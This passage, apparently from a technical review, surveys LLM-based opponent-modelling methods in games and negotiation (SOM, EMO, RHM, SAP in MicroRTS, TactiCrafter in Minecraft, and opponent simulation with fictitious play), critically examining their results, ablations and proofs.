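Cao and colleagues used two of the games from the K-Level Reasoning experiments, "guess 0.8 of the average" and the water auction. Each game had one test player and four opponents, all running on GPT-4o. Every method first received the records of five practice episodes. SOM built its graph from these records and kept it fixed during the test. The table shows averages over seven kinds of opponent, including a group that mixed several reasoning methods. The token counts are for one guessing game.

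| Method | Guessing rounds won | Days survived in the auction | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8% | 5.1 | 246 |
| Chain-of-thought | 35% | 5.8 | 1,609 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 22% | 5.3 | 4,179 |
| Reflexion | 34% | 5.2 | 2,202 |
| K-Level Reasoning | 45% | 7.1 | 1,236 |
| SOM, fixed graph | 53% | 7.8 | 6,402 |

SOM did best in both games. Each average in the guessing game covers 350 rounds, 50 against each kind of opponent, so SOM's lead of 8 percentage points over K-Level Reasoning is roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The lead was largest against the mixed group, where SOM won 64% of rounds compared with 42%. K-Level Reasoning did slightly better against players who answered directly, winning 84% of rounds compared with SOM's 80%.

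SOM also generated five times as much text as K-Level Reasoning, which makes the two harder to compare fairly. More text doesn't guarantee better play, though, since Tree of Thoughts generated more than chain-of-thought and did worse. While SOM was still building its graph, it generated about 34,000 tokens a game.

SOM lost its advantage against four other SOM players, surviving 4.9 days in the auction while K-Level Reasoning survived 6.1 days against the same opponents. Cao and colleagues also tested the methods on Undercover, a word game in which players try to identify the one person with a different word. SOM won more often than the other methods in both roles.

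To measure prediction accuracy, Cao and colleagues divided the size of each error by the opponent's actual choice. They then added SOM's parts one at a time, in guessing games against chain-of-thought players:

| Version | Average prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct links from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate nodes | 27.1% | 51% |
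| With pruning | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

The direct links produced most of the improvement in prediction. The intermediate nodes reduced the prediction error by only 3.3 percentage points, but they raised the win rate by 32 percentage points, which was most of its improvement.

One possible reason is that the error measure scores each prediction separately, while the player's guess depends on their average. Suppose all four opponents choose 20. If SOM predicts 26 for each, every prediction is off by 30%, and the player guesses 0.8 times the predicted average, or about 21, and loses. If SOM predicts 14 for two opponents and 26 for the other two, every prediction is still off by 30%, but the average is correct, so the player guesses 16 and wins. Intermediate nodes may have made the errors cancel more often. They may also have improved the player's choice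 in some other way, for example by giving the model more reasoning steps.

The last two additions, pruning and stored examples, produced gains small enough to be due to chance. With 50 rounds per version, luck could easily change a win rate by 7 points in either direction.

Cao and colleagues also gave the finished graph and examples to weaker models. LLaMA-3-8B's prediction error fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%. Mixtral-8B improved by a similar amount. The stored material was useful, but the weaker models also received examples of GPT-4o's reasoning about the game, which might have helped against any opponent. Testing the models with a graph and examples built from a different opponent would show how much of the benefit was specific to this one.

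### Whether repetition is evidence of truth

SOM's pruning treats an explanation as more credible each time the model generates it. Whether this is justified depends on how often the model would generate the same explanation if it were false.

Suppose the model mentions "urgency" after 80% of bids when urgency drives the opponent. Suppose it also mentions urgency after 60% of bids when urgency doesn't drive the opponent, because the idea sounds plausible in a survival game. Each mention then multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If the model would mention urgency equally often either way, the factor is 1, and even a hundred mentions would leave the odds unchanged.

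A correct prediction is usually much stronger evidence than a mention of urgency. If the true rule predicts a rock-paper-scissors bot's move 90% of the time and a useless rule predicts it a third of the time, each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favor of the true rule by 2.7, and five multiply them by about 143. Five mentions of urgency would multiply the odds by about 4, and only if the mentions were independent.

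The mentions are unlikely to be independent, because the same model writes every reflection from nearly the same prompt. That prompt also describes the graph's nodes, which could make the model more likely to name them again. The model also explains each move after the opponent has made it. It can attribute a high bid to urgency and a low bid to saving money, so the explanation is never tested against a move that could prove it wrong. Hypothetical Minds instead uses each hypothesis to predict the opponent's move before the opponent makes it.

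SOM's counts also never go down. As Cao and colleagues describe the procedure, once two intermediate nodes have counts of at least 2, any new node enters with a count of 1 and disappears in the next pruning step. If the model proposes it again, its count restarts at 1. The graph's nodes could therefore become permanent after as few as four rounds, even if the opponent later changes strategy.

This matters less for SOM than it would for Hypothetical Minds because SOM's nodes are more general. A node such as "opponent's adjustment strategy" is a question whose answer can change from round to round, rather than a claim that can be false, such as "the opponent always plays scissors." Repetition might be a reasonable way to find questions that are often relevant, even if it's a poor way to confirm a claim.

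When a prediction is correct, SOM stores the reasoning behind it as an example, including any steps that were wrong but happened not to matter. It has no rule for removing an example that later leads to mistakes. A line of reasoning that works one time in ten can therefore enter the collection and stay there, while Hypothetical Minds would soon give it a negative value.

A simple experiment could test whether SOM's counts depend on the opponent's behavior by giving SOM the same game records with the opponent's actions shuffled among the rounds. After shuffling, no explanation linking observations to actions would be true. If the same nodes still had the highest counts, the counts would reflect the model's priors rather than the opponent's behavior.

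### EMO: a separate model of each player

In games with several opponents, an agent also has to check whether its beliefs about different players are consistent. *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Zhang and Lu, 2025) presents EMO (Explicit Models of Opponents), which is designed for this. EMO prompts a language model separately for each player to guess that player's hidden role or word, criticise the guess and revise it. Another prompted model, the *central validator*, then checks all the guesses against one another and the rules.

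In a five-player game of Undercover, for example, two of the separate models might each label their player as the undercover. The rules allow only one, so the validator triggers a revision. This check removes contradictions but can't identify the undercover on its own, since choosing any one of the five players would be consistent with the rules.

Yu and colleagues added EMO, which models each opponent separately, to five reasoning methods running on GPT-4 and compared it with a single model of all the opponents. In Undercover, EMO did better in nine of ten comparisons of 100 games each. Its average win rate was 40.4%, compared with 35.6% for the single model, so the benefit was probably real but modest.

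The most direct evidence that EMO helps an agent understand other players comes from Avalon, a game of hidden teams. If the good team completes its quests, the Assassin on the evil team can still win by identifying a player called Merlin. The agent identified Merlin in 59–71% of attempts without EMO, depending on which of five reasoning methods it used, and in 89–92% with EMO. These percentages probably come from small numbers of attempts (91.7% is 11 out of 12), but the results improved with all five methods.

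### RHM: from a belief to a changed policy

A correct prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 6 points each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Defecting scores more points in any single round, whatever the opponent does, so an agent that predicts each move perfectly and plays the best reply to it will always defect. It will score 10 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 28 over ten rounds. A player who always cooperates scores 54, even though Liu and colleagues' version of tit-for-tat always defects in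 the tenth round.

Liu and colleagues found that Hypothetical Minds fell into this trap. Their own system, RHM (Reflective Hypothetical Mind), adds a step that turns the agent's belief into a new policy. After each round, it calculates the agent's *regret*:

regret = best payoff available against the opponent's actual move − payoff received

The agent then scores each candidate policy by its expected payoff against the predicted moves, minus a penalty for regret. If the current policy isn't working, the agent switches to another candidate or prompts the model for a new one.

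RHM returned to cooperation with tit-for-tat, but the regret formula can't explain why. The formula holds the opponent's move fixed, so defecting never causes regret in this game, while cooperating causes a regret of 4 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if the opponent defects. Both parts of the score are calculated one round at a time, and both favour defection. The return to cooperation more likely came from the model's written reflections about the longer run.

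The trap may not be a general fault of Hypothetical Minds either. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Cross and colleagues' original agent scored highest against tit-for-tat, with 52.5 compared with 42.2 for the next best system, because it cooperated more consistently. The two experiments used different models, prompts and payoffs.

Liu and colleagues tested RHM on GPT-4o in four repeated games, with five runs per opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it earned about as much as Hypothetical Minds against opponents that always made the same move, and more against opponents that cycled or copied. Its lead was also large in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields and have many more options. But in the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o earned the most against three of the six opponents.

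Liu and colleagues also present a proof that RHM converges to a Nash equilibrium if the opponent's strategy never changes and is among the hypotheses. But the result they describe is a best response to that fixed strategy, and the two strategies need not form an equilibrium.

An agent can also predict correctly and then ignore its prediction, as GPT-4 often did in Fan and colleagues' experiment. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of failure in cooperative cooking games. Its *belief-action gap* is the share of decisions in which an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but chooses a task that doesn't complement it. The researchers narrowed the gap with an agent that abandons its current task only when its partner's actions contradict its belief. Simpler rules for when to replan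 could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times an episode, roughly a hundred times as often as their agent.

The same measure would be easy to apply to rock-paper-scissors, where exactly one move beats each predicted move. Researchers could count how often RHM and Hypothetical Minds predict the opponent's move correctly but don't play the move that beats it.

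## Strategy-Augmented Planning: searching a learned table of match-ups

Hypothetical Minds prompts a language model both to explain the opponent and to choose the reply. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (SAP; Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates these two jobs. In SAP, the language model labels the opponent's strategy, and a small neural network trained on earlier matches predicts which strategy would beat it. The language model then turns that strategy into a plan.

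### MicroRTS

SAP plays MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game for AI research. Two players start in mirrored positions on a grid. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, including barracks, which produce three kinds of soldier. In principle, the three kinds beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Light units are fast enough to catch ranged units, ranged units can stay out of reach of slow heavy units, and heavy units withstand light units' weak attacks. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's units and buildings.

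Both players act at the same time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, both also see the whole map, so each can see the other's units but not its intentions.

A game can last thousands of steps, too many to call a language model at every step. Instead, the model writes plans using five commands: move a unit, harvest, build, produce a unit and attack. Ordinary code turns each command into game actions.

Most language models know little about MicroRTS. In *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models five factual questions about the game, such as how long a base takes to build. Six got every question wrong, although the models did far better on similar questions about the popular game StarCraft II.

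### Building the table

SAP describes every strategy by six features:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Economy | One or two workers harvest |
| Barracks | Build at a set level of 5 to 10 resources, or never |
| Units | A mix of workers, light, heavy and ranged units |
| Aggression | Attack or defend |
| Attack target | Buildings or units, if attacking |
| Defence range | One of four distances from the base, if defending |

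If every mix of the four unit types is allowed, this gives 2 × 7 × 15 × 6 = 1,260 strategies. A few make no sense, such as those that train heavy units without barracks.

Before any real game, Xu and colleagues prepared the system as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 50 different strategies. The researchers split them at random into 30 "seen" and 20 "unseen" ones.
2. The 30 seen strategies played each other, with the same model turning each strategy into plans. This produced 30 × 30 = 900 results.
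3. The researchers trained the *strategy evaluation network* on these results. It takes two strategies as lists of numbers and outputs U, the probability that the first beats the second.

For a match with result r (1 for a win, 0 otherwise), the training penalty is:

loss = −[r log U + (1 − r) log(1 − U)]

If the first strategy won, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

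A full table of 1,260 strategies against each other has about 1.6 million entries, and the network must estimate all of them from 900 results. It can do this only if the features combine in regular ways, for example if ranged units do well against heavy units regardless of how many workers are harvesting.

Xu and colleagues also state that r is the same when the two strategies swap places, because the map is symmetrical. This can't be right for a probability of winning, since two strategies can't each beat the other 90% of the time. They probably mean that a strategy's chances don't depend on which corner it starts in.

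### From observed moves to a plan

Suppose an opponent has been playing for 400 steps. A rule-based program summarises its moves, for instance by counting harvesting actions and recording where its units have been. The language model reads the summary and labels each feature:

| Summary | Label |
|---|---|
| One worker has been harvesting | Economy: one worker |
| The barracks went up at 8 resources | Barracks: at 8 resources |
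| The barracks has produced two heavy units | Units: heavy |
| No unit has attacked | Aggression: defend |
| The heavy units have stayed near the base | Defence range: close |

The program then pairs this strategy with every possible reply and uses the network to predict each reply's probability of winning. The network might predict 0.35 for an attack with light units, 0.52 for heavy units and 0.84 for ranged units and workers. The program always chooses the reply with the highest probability, so its choice is a best response according to the network's predictions.

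Finally, the language model turns the reply into commands. In Xu and colleagues' example plan, it sends workers to mine, trains two more, builds barracks once it has 7 resources, trains ranged units and attacks the enemy's workers. The prompt also includes expert tips on carrying out a strategy, such as alternating the sides on which new units appear so that they don't block each other.

SAP repeats the whole process every 200 steps. The first label, at step 0, can only be a guess because the opponent hasn't moved.

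### Results against other players

SAP won 97% of its games on average across five kinds of opponent, all running on the same language model. The best player without a strategy, which had only the expert tips, averaged 52%. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as an 85% improvement because 97 is about 1.85 times 52.

Those averages cover different opponents, since no player faced itself. The tips-only player's average includes its games against SAP, all of which it lost. Against the same set of opponents, each following one of the 50 written strategies, SAP won 92.5% of its games and the tips-only player won 31%, a wider gap than between the averages.

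These opponents suited SAP unusually well. The same model had written their strategies in terms of the same six features, so the correct label was always available. SAP did slightly better against unseen strategies (95%) than seen ones (90%), but Xu and colleagues think this is because the seen set contained more strong strategies.

The game's existing bots, which don't follow the six features, are a harder test. SAP beat four of them more often than two agents trained by reinforcement learning did. One of the four was CoacAI, a scripted bot that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. SAP did slightly worse than the trained agents against two bots and about as well against the rest, even though the trained agents chose actions at every step and SAP planned only once every 200 steps.

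An agent can do well against bots without modeling its opponent's strategy, though. Cui and colleagues' planner, which uses the same five commands but has no opponent model, scored higher against a set of five bots than CoacAI did. It ran on the older Qwen2-72B, with expert tips and two worked examples. Xu and colleagues didn't test SAP without its opponent labels against the bots, so it isn't clear how much the labels helped in those games.

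### What each part contributed

Xu and colleagues removed parts of SAP and played the reduced versions against the written strategies. The last row of the table comes from their main comparison.

| Version | Against seen strategies | Against unseen strategies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAP | 90.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| New label only after each game | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| Language model picks the counter | 78.9% | 91.7% | 85.3% |
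| No expert tips | 43.3% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Expert tips but no strategy | 16.7% | 45.0% | 30.8% |

The tips made by far the largest difference. Without them, SAP still labelled the opponent and searched for a counter, but its win rate fell by 37.5 percentage points. Replacing the network with the language model's own choice lowered it by only 7.2 points. Most of SAP's success therefore depended on turning a strategy into a workable plan, and several of the tips would help against any opponent.

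The model probably needed so much help partly because it didn't know the rules, but knowing a game well may not be enough. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) describes a "Knowing-Doing Gap" in StarCraft II, where language-model agents reason well about a plan and then fail to carry it out.

The network's own contribution is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 90 games against seen strategies and 60 against unseen ones. If so, the 7.2-point advantage is about twice its standard error. Most of that advantage came from the seen strategies, whose matches the network had trained on. Against unseen strategies the advantage was 3.3 points, or two games in 60, which could easily be luck.

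The last row of the table shows that the tips alone were not enough either. Following a strategy helped a great deal, but a strategy can help by keeping the model's plans consistent, even if it doesn't counter the opponent.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often the model labelled its opponents correctly. When they gave the network the opponent's true strategy, the chosen counters won 93.3% of games against unseen strategies. SAP won 95% with its own labels. Either the labels were nearly always right, or the counters worked well even when the labels were wrong. Testing SAP with the label of a randomly chosen opponent would show which explanation is right.

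### Whether one good strategy would do as well

The most important missing comparison is with a player that uses the best single strategy in every game. Players that followed one of the 30 seen strategies won 65% on average, but that figure includes weak strategies as well as strong ones. The 900 training matches already contained enough data to identify the best one, so this comparison would have taken little extra work.

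*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a later MicroRTS system that does not use a language model. One neural network is trained to control units under high-level commands, such as "train heavy units". A second component, the strategist, chooses the commands based on observations of the opponent.

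Leenders and colleagues compared this system with a network of the same design trained without commands. Against obiBotKenobi, a strong bot that neither had met in training, the system had a win rate of 97%, compared with 55% for the network trained without commands. But an agent that kept one set of commands for the whole game, chosen in advance for each opponent, did about as well as the strategist. They conclude that the gain came from training with commands and having a good set to follow, not from adapting to the opponent.

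Leenders and colleagues also measured how much any strategist could gain by adapting to its opponent. They tried 18 fixed sets of commands against 12 opponents, with 20 games per pairing, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The best single set, which expanded the economy and trained light units, scored 0.921. Choosing the best set for each opponent scored 0.954. Even that small advantage was partly due to chance, because the highest of 18 noisy results tends to be a lucky one. When they chose the sets using half the games and scored them on the other half, choosing per opponent scored 0.011 lower than using a single set.

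Light units had the best score, or came within 0.02 of it, against every opponent except CoacAI. They scored 1.00 against a bot that attacks with heavy units, which are supposed to counter light ones. How well the agent controlled its units evidently mattered more than which unit type counters which.

The result from Leenders and colleagues shows that an agent can win nearly all its MicroRTS games with almost no adaptation, so a high win rate in this game is weak evidence of opponent modelling. It doesn't prove that SAP's labels were useless, because Leenders and colleagues used a larger map, different strategies and a much more skilful controller.

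### When the label or the prediction is wrong

SAP settles on one label and plays the best counter to it, much as BIDDER settles on one rating of the opponent's hand. Leenders and colleagues' results show how costly a mistake can be. The table gives their agent's average score with two kinds of army:

| Opponent | Light units | Ranged units |
|---|---|---|
| CoacAI | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| obiBotKenobi | 0.97 | 0.11 |

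Suppose the opponent is one of these two bots and q is the probability that it is CoacAI. Switching from light to ranged units gains 0.27 if it is CoacAI and loses 0.86 if it isn't, so switching raises the expected score only when q is above 0.86/1.13, or about 76%. An agent that acts on the most likely label would switch when q is 51%. It would then score 0.56 on average, compared with 0.85 if it had stayed with light units.

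Leenders and colleagues' strategist reduces this risk by averaging over the opponents it might be facing, as the Bayesian best response does in poker. It estimates each opponent's probability from how often the observed pattern of features, such as the enemy's buildings, unit types and number of workers, occurred with that opponent in training. It treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of familiar ones. SAP could do the same if the language model gave probabilities for several labels.

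Even if the opponent's strategy is labelled correctly, the predicted counter may be bad. The strategy evaluation network had a false-positive rate of 16% on test matches, meaning it predicted a win in 16% of the match-ups that weren't wins. These errors matter most against strong opponents, which few strategies beat. Suppose the network also recognises 84% of real wins. If half of all strategies beat the opponent, 16% of the predicted wins are false, but if only a tenth do, 63% are false.

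SAP picks the strategy with the highest prediction, which is safer than picking any strategy predicted to win but favours those the network overrates. The 93.3% win rate with true labels suggests that the search usually found good counters. However, good counters were common in that test, since the seen strategies beat the unseen ones 53% of the time even when they weren't chosen as counters.

The network's predictions also don't account for the current position. It was trained on whole games in which both players started equal, but SAP uses it again every 200 steps. By then, the player may have spent its resources on light units, and the strategy with the best chance from the start may no longer be the best. Leenders and colleagues' strategist uses separate payoffs for different stages of the game and for whether the player is ahead, level or behind. After the opening, it usually changes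 only one command at a time.

SAP has no protection against an opponent that sets a trap. Its summary covers the game from the first step, so an opponent that defends for a long time and then attacks could still look defensive for a while after it starts attacking. The search also doesn't limit how badly the chosen strategy could lose to a different opponent.

*Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) shows one way to add a limit. It treated the choice between existing bots as a game and tested both equilibrium play and safe exploitation as ways to choose. The results suggest that departing from equilibrium is useful against weak opponents. SAP's network already predicts the result for every pair of strategies, so a solver could use these predictions to compute an equilibrium mix or a restricted response. The protection would depend on how accurate the predictions are,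 and would cover only opponents that the six features can describe.

### Larger maps

On a 16 × 16 map, SAP won 87.8% of games against seen strategies and 88.3% against unseen ones. It still won every game against the players without strategies. Xu and colleagues say that larger maps make it harder to plan for a fixed period ahead, but the drop from the 8 × 8 map against unseen strategies was about four games in 60 and could be due to chance.

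Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each map needs its own network because the best strategy can change with the map. If a match lasts 2,000 steps, each side writes ten plans, so 900 such matches require 18,000 plans.

Results can also depend on details that the six features leave out, such as which player number a bot is assigned. Leenders and colleagues found that on one 16 × 16 map, CoacAI lost all ten games as player 0 against a simple bot that attacks with workers, but won all ten as player 1. A network whose only inputs are the two strategies can't predict such a reversal.

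### PillagerBench: inferring tactics from chat

In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested opponent modelling more directly, using the building game Minecraft. Two teams of two agents compete in two-minute episodes. In the Mushroom War scenario, they harvest mushrooms and can sabotage the other team's area. In the Dash & Dine scenario, they grow crops and cook food for points, and can destroy crops the other team needs.

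Their agent, TactiCrafter, runs on GPT-4o and describes the opponents in words. After each episode, it does the following:

1. Read the other team's chat messages and its own previous description of that team's tactics, which starts as "unknown".
2. Write a new description.
3. Use it, along with a record of what happened and a list of the game's causes and effects, to write up to six lines of tactics for the next episode.

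The software automatically posts many of the agents' actions in chat, which makes the inference easier. TactiCrafter mostly has to summarise what the other team did and predict whether it will do the same again.

Against scripted opponents, TactiCrafter won 46% of episodes, compared with 42% for a simpler GPT-4o agent that wrote code once per episode. Without its opponent model, TactiCrafter won 45%. The full test has 150 episodes, so each win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the one-point difference is too small to be evidence that the opponent model helped. With the opponent model, TactiCrafter scored more points but denied fewer points to the other team.

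Another experiment gave more encouraging results. TactiCrafter played five episodes against one opponent, then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one:

| Scenario | Win rate, same opponent | Win rate, different opponent | Average lead, same opponent | Average lead, different opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | 33% | 33% | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Dash & Dine | 60% | 44% | +2.7 | −2.0 |

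Schipper and colleagues interpret this as strong adaptation to specific opponents. But each same-opponent figure comes from only about 15 episodes (five opponents per scenario, three repetitions), so the 16-point difference in Dash & Dine could be luck. TactiCrafter also kept its own tactics and the record of the previous episode, so it could have learned what worked by trial and error. Repeating the experiment without the opponent model would show whether the written description mattered.

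Specialising against one opponent can also make an agent worse against others. When TactiCrafter practised against a copy of itself, its results against the scripted opponents improved in Mushroom War. But in Dash & Dine, where the opponent's choices matter more, its average lead of 3 points became a deficit of 5.2 after 20 episodes. Schipper and colleagues suggest deleting the description of the old opponent before meeting a new one, while keeping what the agent has learned about the game.

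## Simulating the opponent in repeated negotiation

TactiCrafter describes the other team in words and plans around the description. A language model can also simulate the opponent, which lets an agent test a move before making it. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in repeated negotiations, adapting a learning rule from around 1950 called fictitious play.

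### Fictitious play and its smooth form

In *fictitious play*, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to it. In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that when both players do this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium.

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the second player has shown heads in 6 of 10 rounds. Heads would have earned the first player an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points a round against that record, and tails −0.2, so a first player using fictitious play shows heads next.

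An opponent who knows the rule can do the same calculation, show tails and win, and can win every later round the same way. The adaptive rock-paper-scissors bots have the same weakness. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that an opponent can defeat any rule that never randomises.

*Smooth fictitious play* therefore chooses better replies more often, but not always. In the version from Fudenberg and Levine's *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995), the probability of action a is:

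P(a) = exp(κ u(a, f)) / (sum of exp(κ u(b, f)) over all actions b)

Here f is the record of the opponent's move frequencies, u(a, f) is the average payoff of a against that record, and κ controls how strongly the player favours the better reply. In the example, the player shows heads 69% of the time if κ is 2 and 98% if κ is 10. If the opponent keeps showing the opposite of whichever side the player favours, the recorded frequencies stay close to 50%. When the record is 51% heads, a player with κ = 2 shows heads only 52% of the time, so the opponent gains almost nothing.

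Whatever the opponent does, this player earns nearly as much as it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. The shortfall is the player's *regret*. Liu and colleagues analyse a similar rule, which adds random noise to each action's average payoff, picks the action with the highest total and shrinks the noise over time. Its expected regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Rules with this property are called *no-regret* rules.

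### Rehearsing a negotiation

Fictitious play doesn't carry over directly to negotiation, because nobody can list every possible message and compare their payoffs. Liu and colleagues use language models instead. At each turn, the agent does the following:

1. Review the earlier negotiations and their results, brainstorm N different strategies, and write a message for each. N is usually 5.
2. Give a second model, the *imitator*, the rules and the transcripts. Ask it to summarise the opponent's habits and reply as the opponent would.
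3. Play out each candidate message to the end of the negotiation. The imitator takes the opponent's turns, and the ordinary language model takes the agent's later turns.
4. Send the message that earned the most in simulation.

BIDDER also looked ahead, but only a few moves and without records of earlier games. In this method, the imitator can learn from past negotiations, for example, that a particular seller always drops the price after a second refusal.

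Liu and colleagues also prove that no fixed way of negotiating works against everyone. For any fixed negotiator, there could be an opponent who accepts only after hearing the message the negotiator is least likely to send. With 1,000 possible messages, the negotiator would earn at most a thousandth of what a best response would. Such an opponent is artificial, but the example shows why training in advance can't fully replace adapting to the opponent.

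### The games, opponents and results

In the buyer-seller game, an item costs the seller 43 to produce, and the buyer can pay up to 63. A deal at price p earns the seller p − 43 and the buyer 63 − p, so they split a total of 20. If they don't agree within the turn limit, usually 10, both get nothing.

In the resource exchange game, each player starts with 25 units of a resource they value at 0.5 each and 5 units of one they value at 2.5 each. The other player's values are the reverse. If they swap all of their less valued units, each gains 50. The most that one player can gain without making the other worse off is 60.

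The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also kept a full record of earlier negotiations and could adapt. Liu and colleagues compared their agent with a plain model and several alternatives. The table shows the gain over the plain model, averaged over three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3) and both roles or turn orders. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit, so the figures can only be used to compare methods within a game.

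| Method | Buyer-seller | Resource exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One model simulates everything in a single response | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| Imitator, with candidates drafted independently | +2.0 | +11.7 |
| A judge model picks the best candidate | +5.6 | +8.8 |
| Imitator, with brainstormed candidates (full method) | +9.0 | +15.1 |

The full method had the highest average in both games. For Claude and Qwen, the two models with a thinking mode, thinking for longer added 2.8 in the buyer-seller game and 9.1 in resource exchange, while the full method added 8.6 and 17.8. Simulating both sides in one response also did worse than using a separate imitator. K-Level Reasoning likewise did better with separate calls.

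The judge is the most useful comparison because it also received the negotiation history but didn't simulate the opponent's replies. The full method beat it by 3.4 in the buyer-seller game and 6.3 in resource exchange. If the reported margins are standard errors, both differences are more than twice their standard error. In the buyer-seller game, brainstorming added 7.0 to the method with the imitator, about twice the gain from replacing the judge with simulation.

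The agent's rewards also improved more over repeated negotiations than those of the alternatives. This could be because it learned about its opponent, or just because it got better at the game. To check the imitator directly, Liu and colleagues compared the candidate it ranked best with the one that performed best in simulations with the actual opponent. The two matched more often as the record grew, which is good evidence that the imitator was learning. Giving the imitator transcripts from a different opponent would show how much this learning contributed to the agent's rewards.

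The method also worked when the opponent's private cost or budget changed every time, so the agent wasn't just memorising a price. With Gemini as its underlying model, the agent gained 5.4 to 6.9 as a buyer and 4.1 to 5.2 as a seller against opponents running on Claude, Qwen and Llama. It also did better than three existing ways of adapting, including one based on EMO in which a model predicts the opponent's private cost or budget but doesn't simulate the opponent's replies.

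### The effect of more candidates

Liu and colleagues varied N in a separate test with 20 runs per setting. The last column shows the Gemini agent's token use as a multiple of the plain model's.

| N | Gemini | Claude | Qwen | Llama | Tokens (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.3 | +3.1 | +3.6 | +1.9 | 6× |
| 4 | +12.1 | +4.7 | +10.7 | +8.8 | 11× |
| 6 | +12.9 | +3.7 | +11.5 | +13.3 | 22× |
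| 8 | +11.6 | +5.3 | +12.8 | +14.1 | 26× |
| 10 | +12.7 | +6.5 | +10.1 | +14.6 | 29× |

Most of the benefit came by N = 4, except with Llama, which improved up to about N = 6. Later differences are small compared with the margins of error, which mostly range from 3 to 9. Extra candidates may help less because good strategies start to repeat. With more candidates, the selected message is also more likely to be one whose simulation went unusually well by chance.

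### When the average misleads

An opponent's average past behaviour is a poor guide after the opponent changes strategy. Suppose a seller accepts 50 in the first 20 negotiations and then refuses anything below 58. A final offer of 50 earns the buyer 13 if the seller accepts, while an offer of 58 earns 5 for certain. After n refusals, an imitator that reproduces the seller's average behaviour accepts 50 with probability 20/(20 + n). A buyer relying on this imitator would keep offering 50, and earning nothing, until 13 × 20/(20 + n) fell below 5, which takes more than 30 refusals.

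A language model can do better than this because it can detect that recent transcripts differ from older ones. The opponents in Liu and colleagues' study adapted as their records grew, but none was designed to switch strategies abruptly, so the results don't show how quickly the imitator would adjust to such a switch.

Averages also hide simple patterns, such as alternating between heads and tails in Matching Pennies. Fudenberg and Levine solve this by keeping a separate average for each situation, such as "after heads" and "after tails", much like the larger opponent tables in the rock-paper-scissors programs. But dividing the record into more situations leaves less data for each.

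The no-regret guarantee also doesn't account for the player's influence on the opponent. In Fudenberg and Levine's example, always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies the guarantee but does badly against tit-for-tat. Hypothetical Minds had the same problem. Liu and colleagues' simulations partly avoid it because they include the opponent's later replies, but they stop at the end of the current negotiation. If a buyer agrees to 60 today, the seller may hold out for 60 tomorrow, and the simulated reward doesn't include that effect.

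The imitator may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues tell it to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent when it is uncertain. Suppose the buyer values the item at 63, and the seller would accept a final offer of 50 with probability 40% and 55 with probability 90%. The buyer should offer 55, which earns 7.2 on average, rather than 50, which earns 5.2. If the imitator raises the first probability to 70%, offering 50 appears to earn 9.1, so the buyer offers 50. The real seller's refusals are added to the transcripts and can correct the imitator. Optimism therefore encourages useful experiments but makes some early negotiations worse.

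Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much an inaccurate imitation of the opponent can distort the estimated value of a plan. Let ε be the largest difference, at a given turn, between the probabilities that the imitator and the real opponent give to any set of replies. If rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, the estimate is wrong by at most the sum of ε over the opponent's remaining turns. For example, if ε is 0.05 at each of five remaining turns, the error is at most 0.25.

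They also state that the plan that works best against the imitator earns at most ε less against the real opponent than the best possible plan. The correct limit is 2ε, because the imitator can underrate one plan by ε and overrate another by ε. Suppose the opponent would accept offer A 59% of the time and offer B 41%, but the imitator accepts them 49% and 51% of the time. The agent chooses B, which lowers its chance of a deal by 18 percentage points even though ε is 0.10. The limit is also hard to apply to free text, because an imitator that refuses in different words from the real opponent counts as wrong even if the wording makes no difference.

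### Opponents who take advantage of a learner

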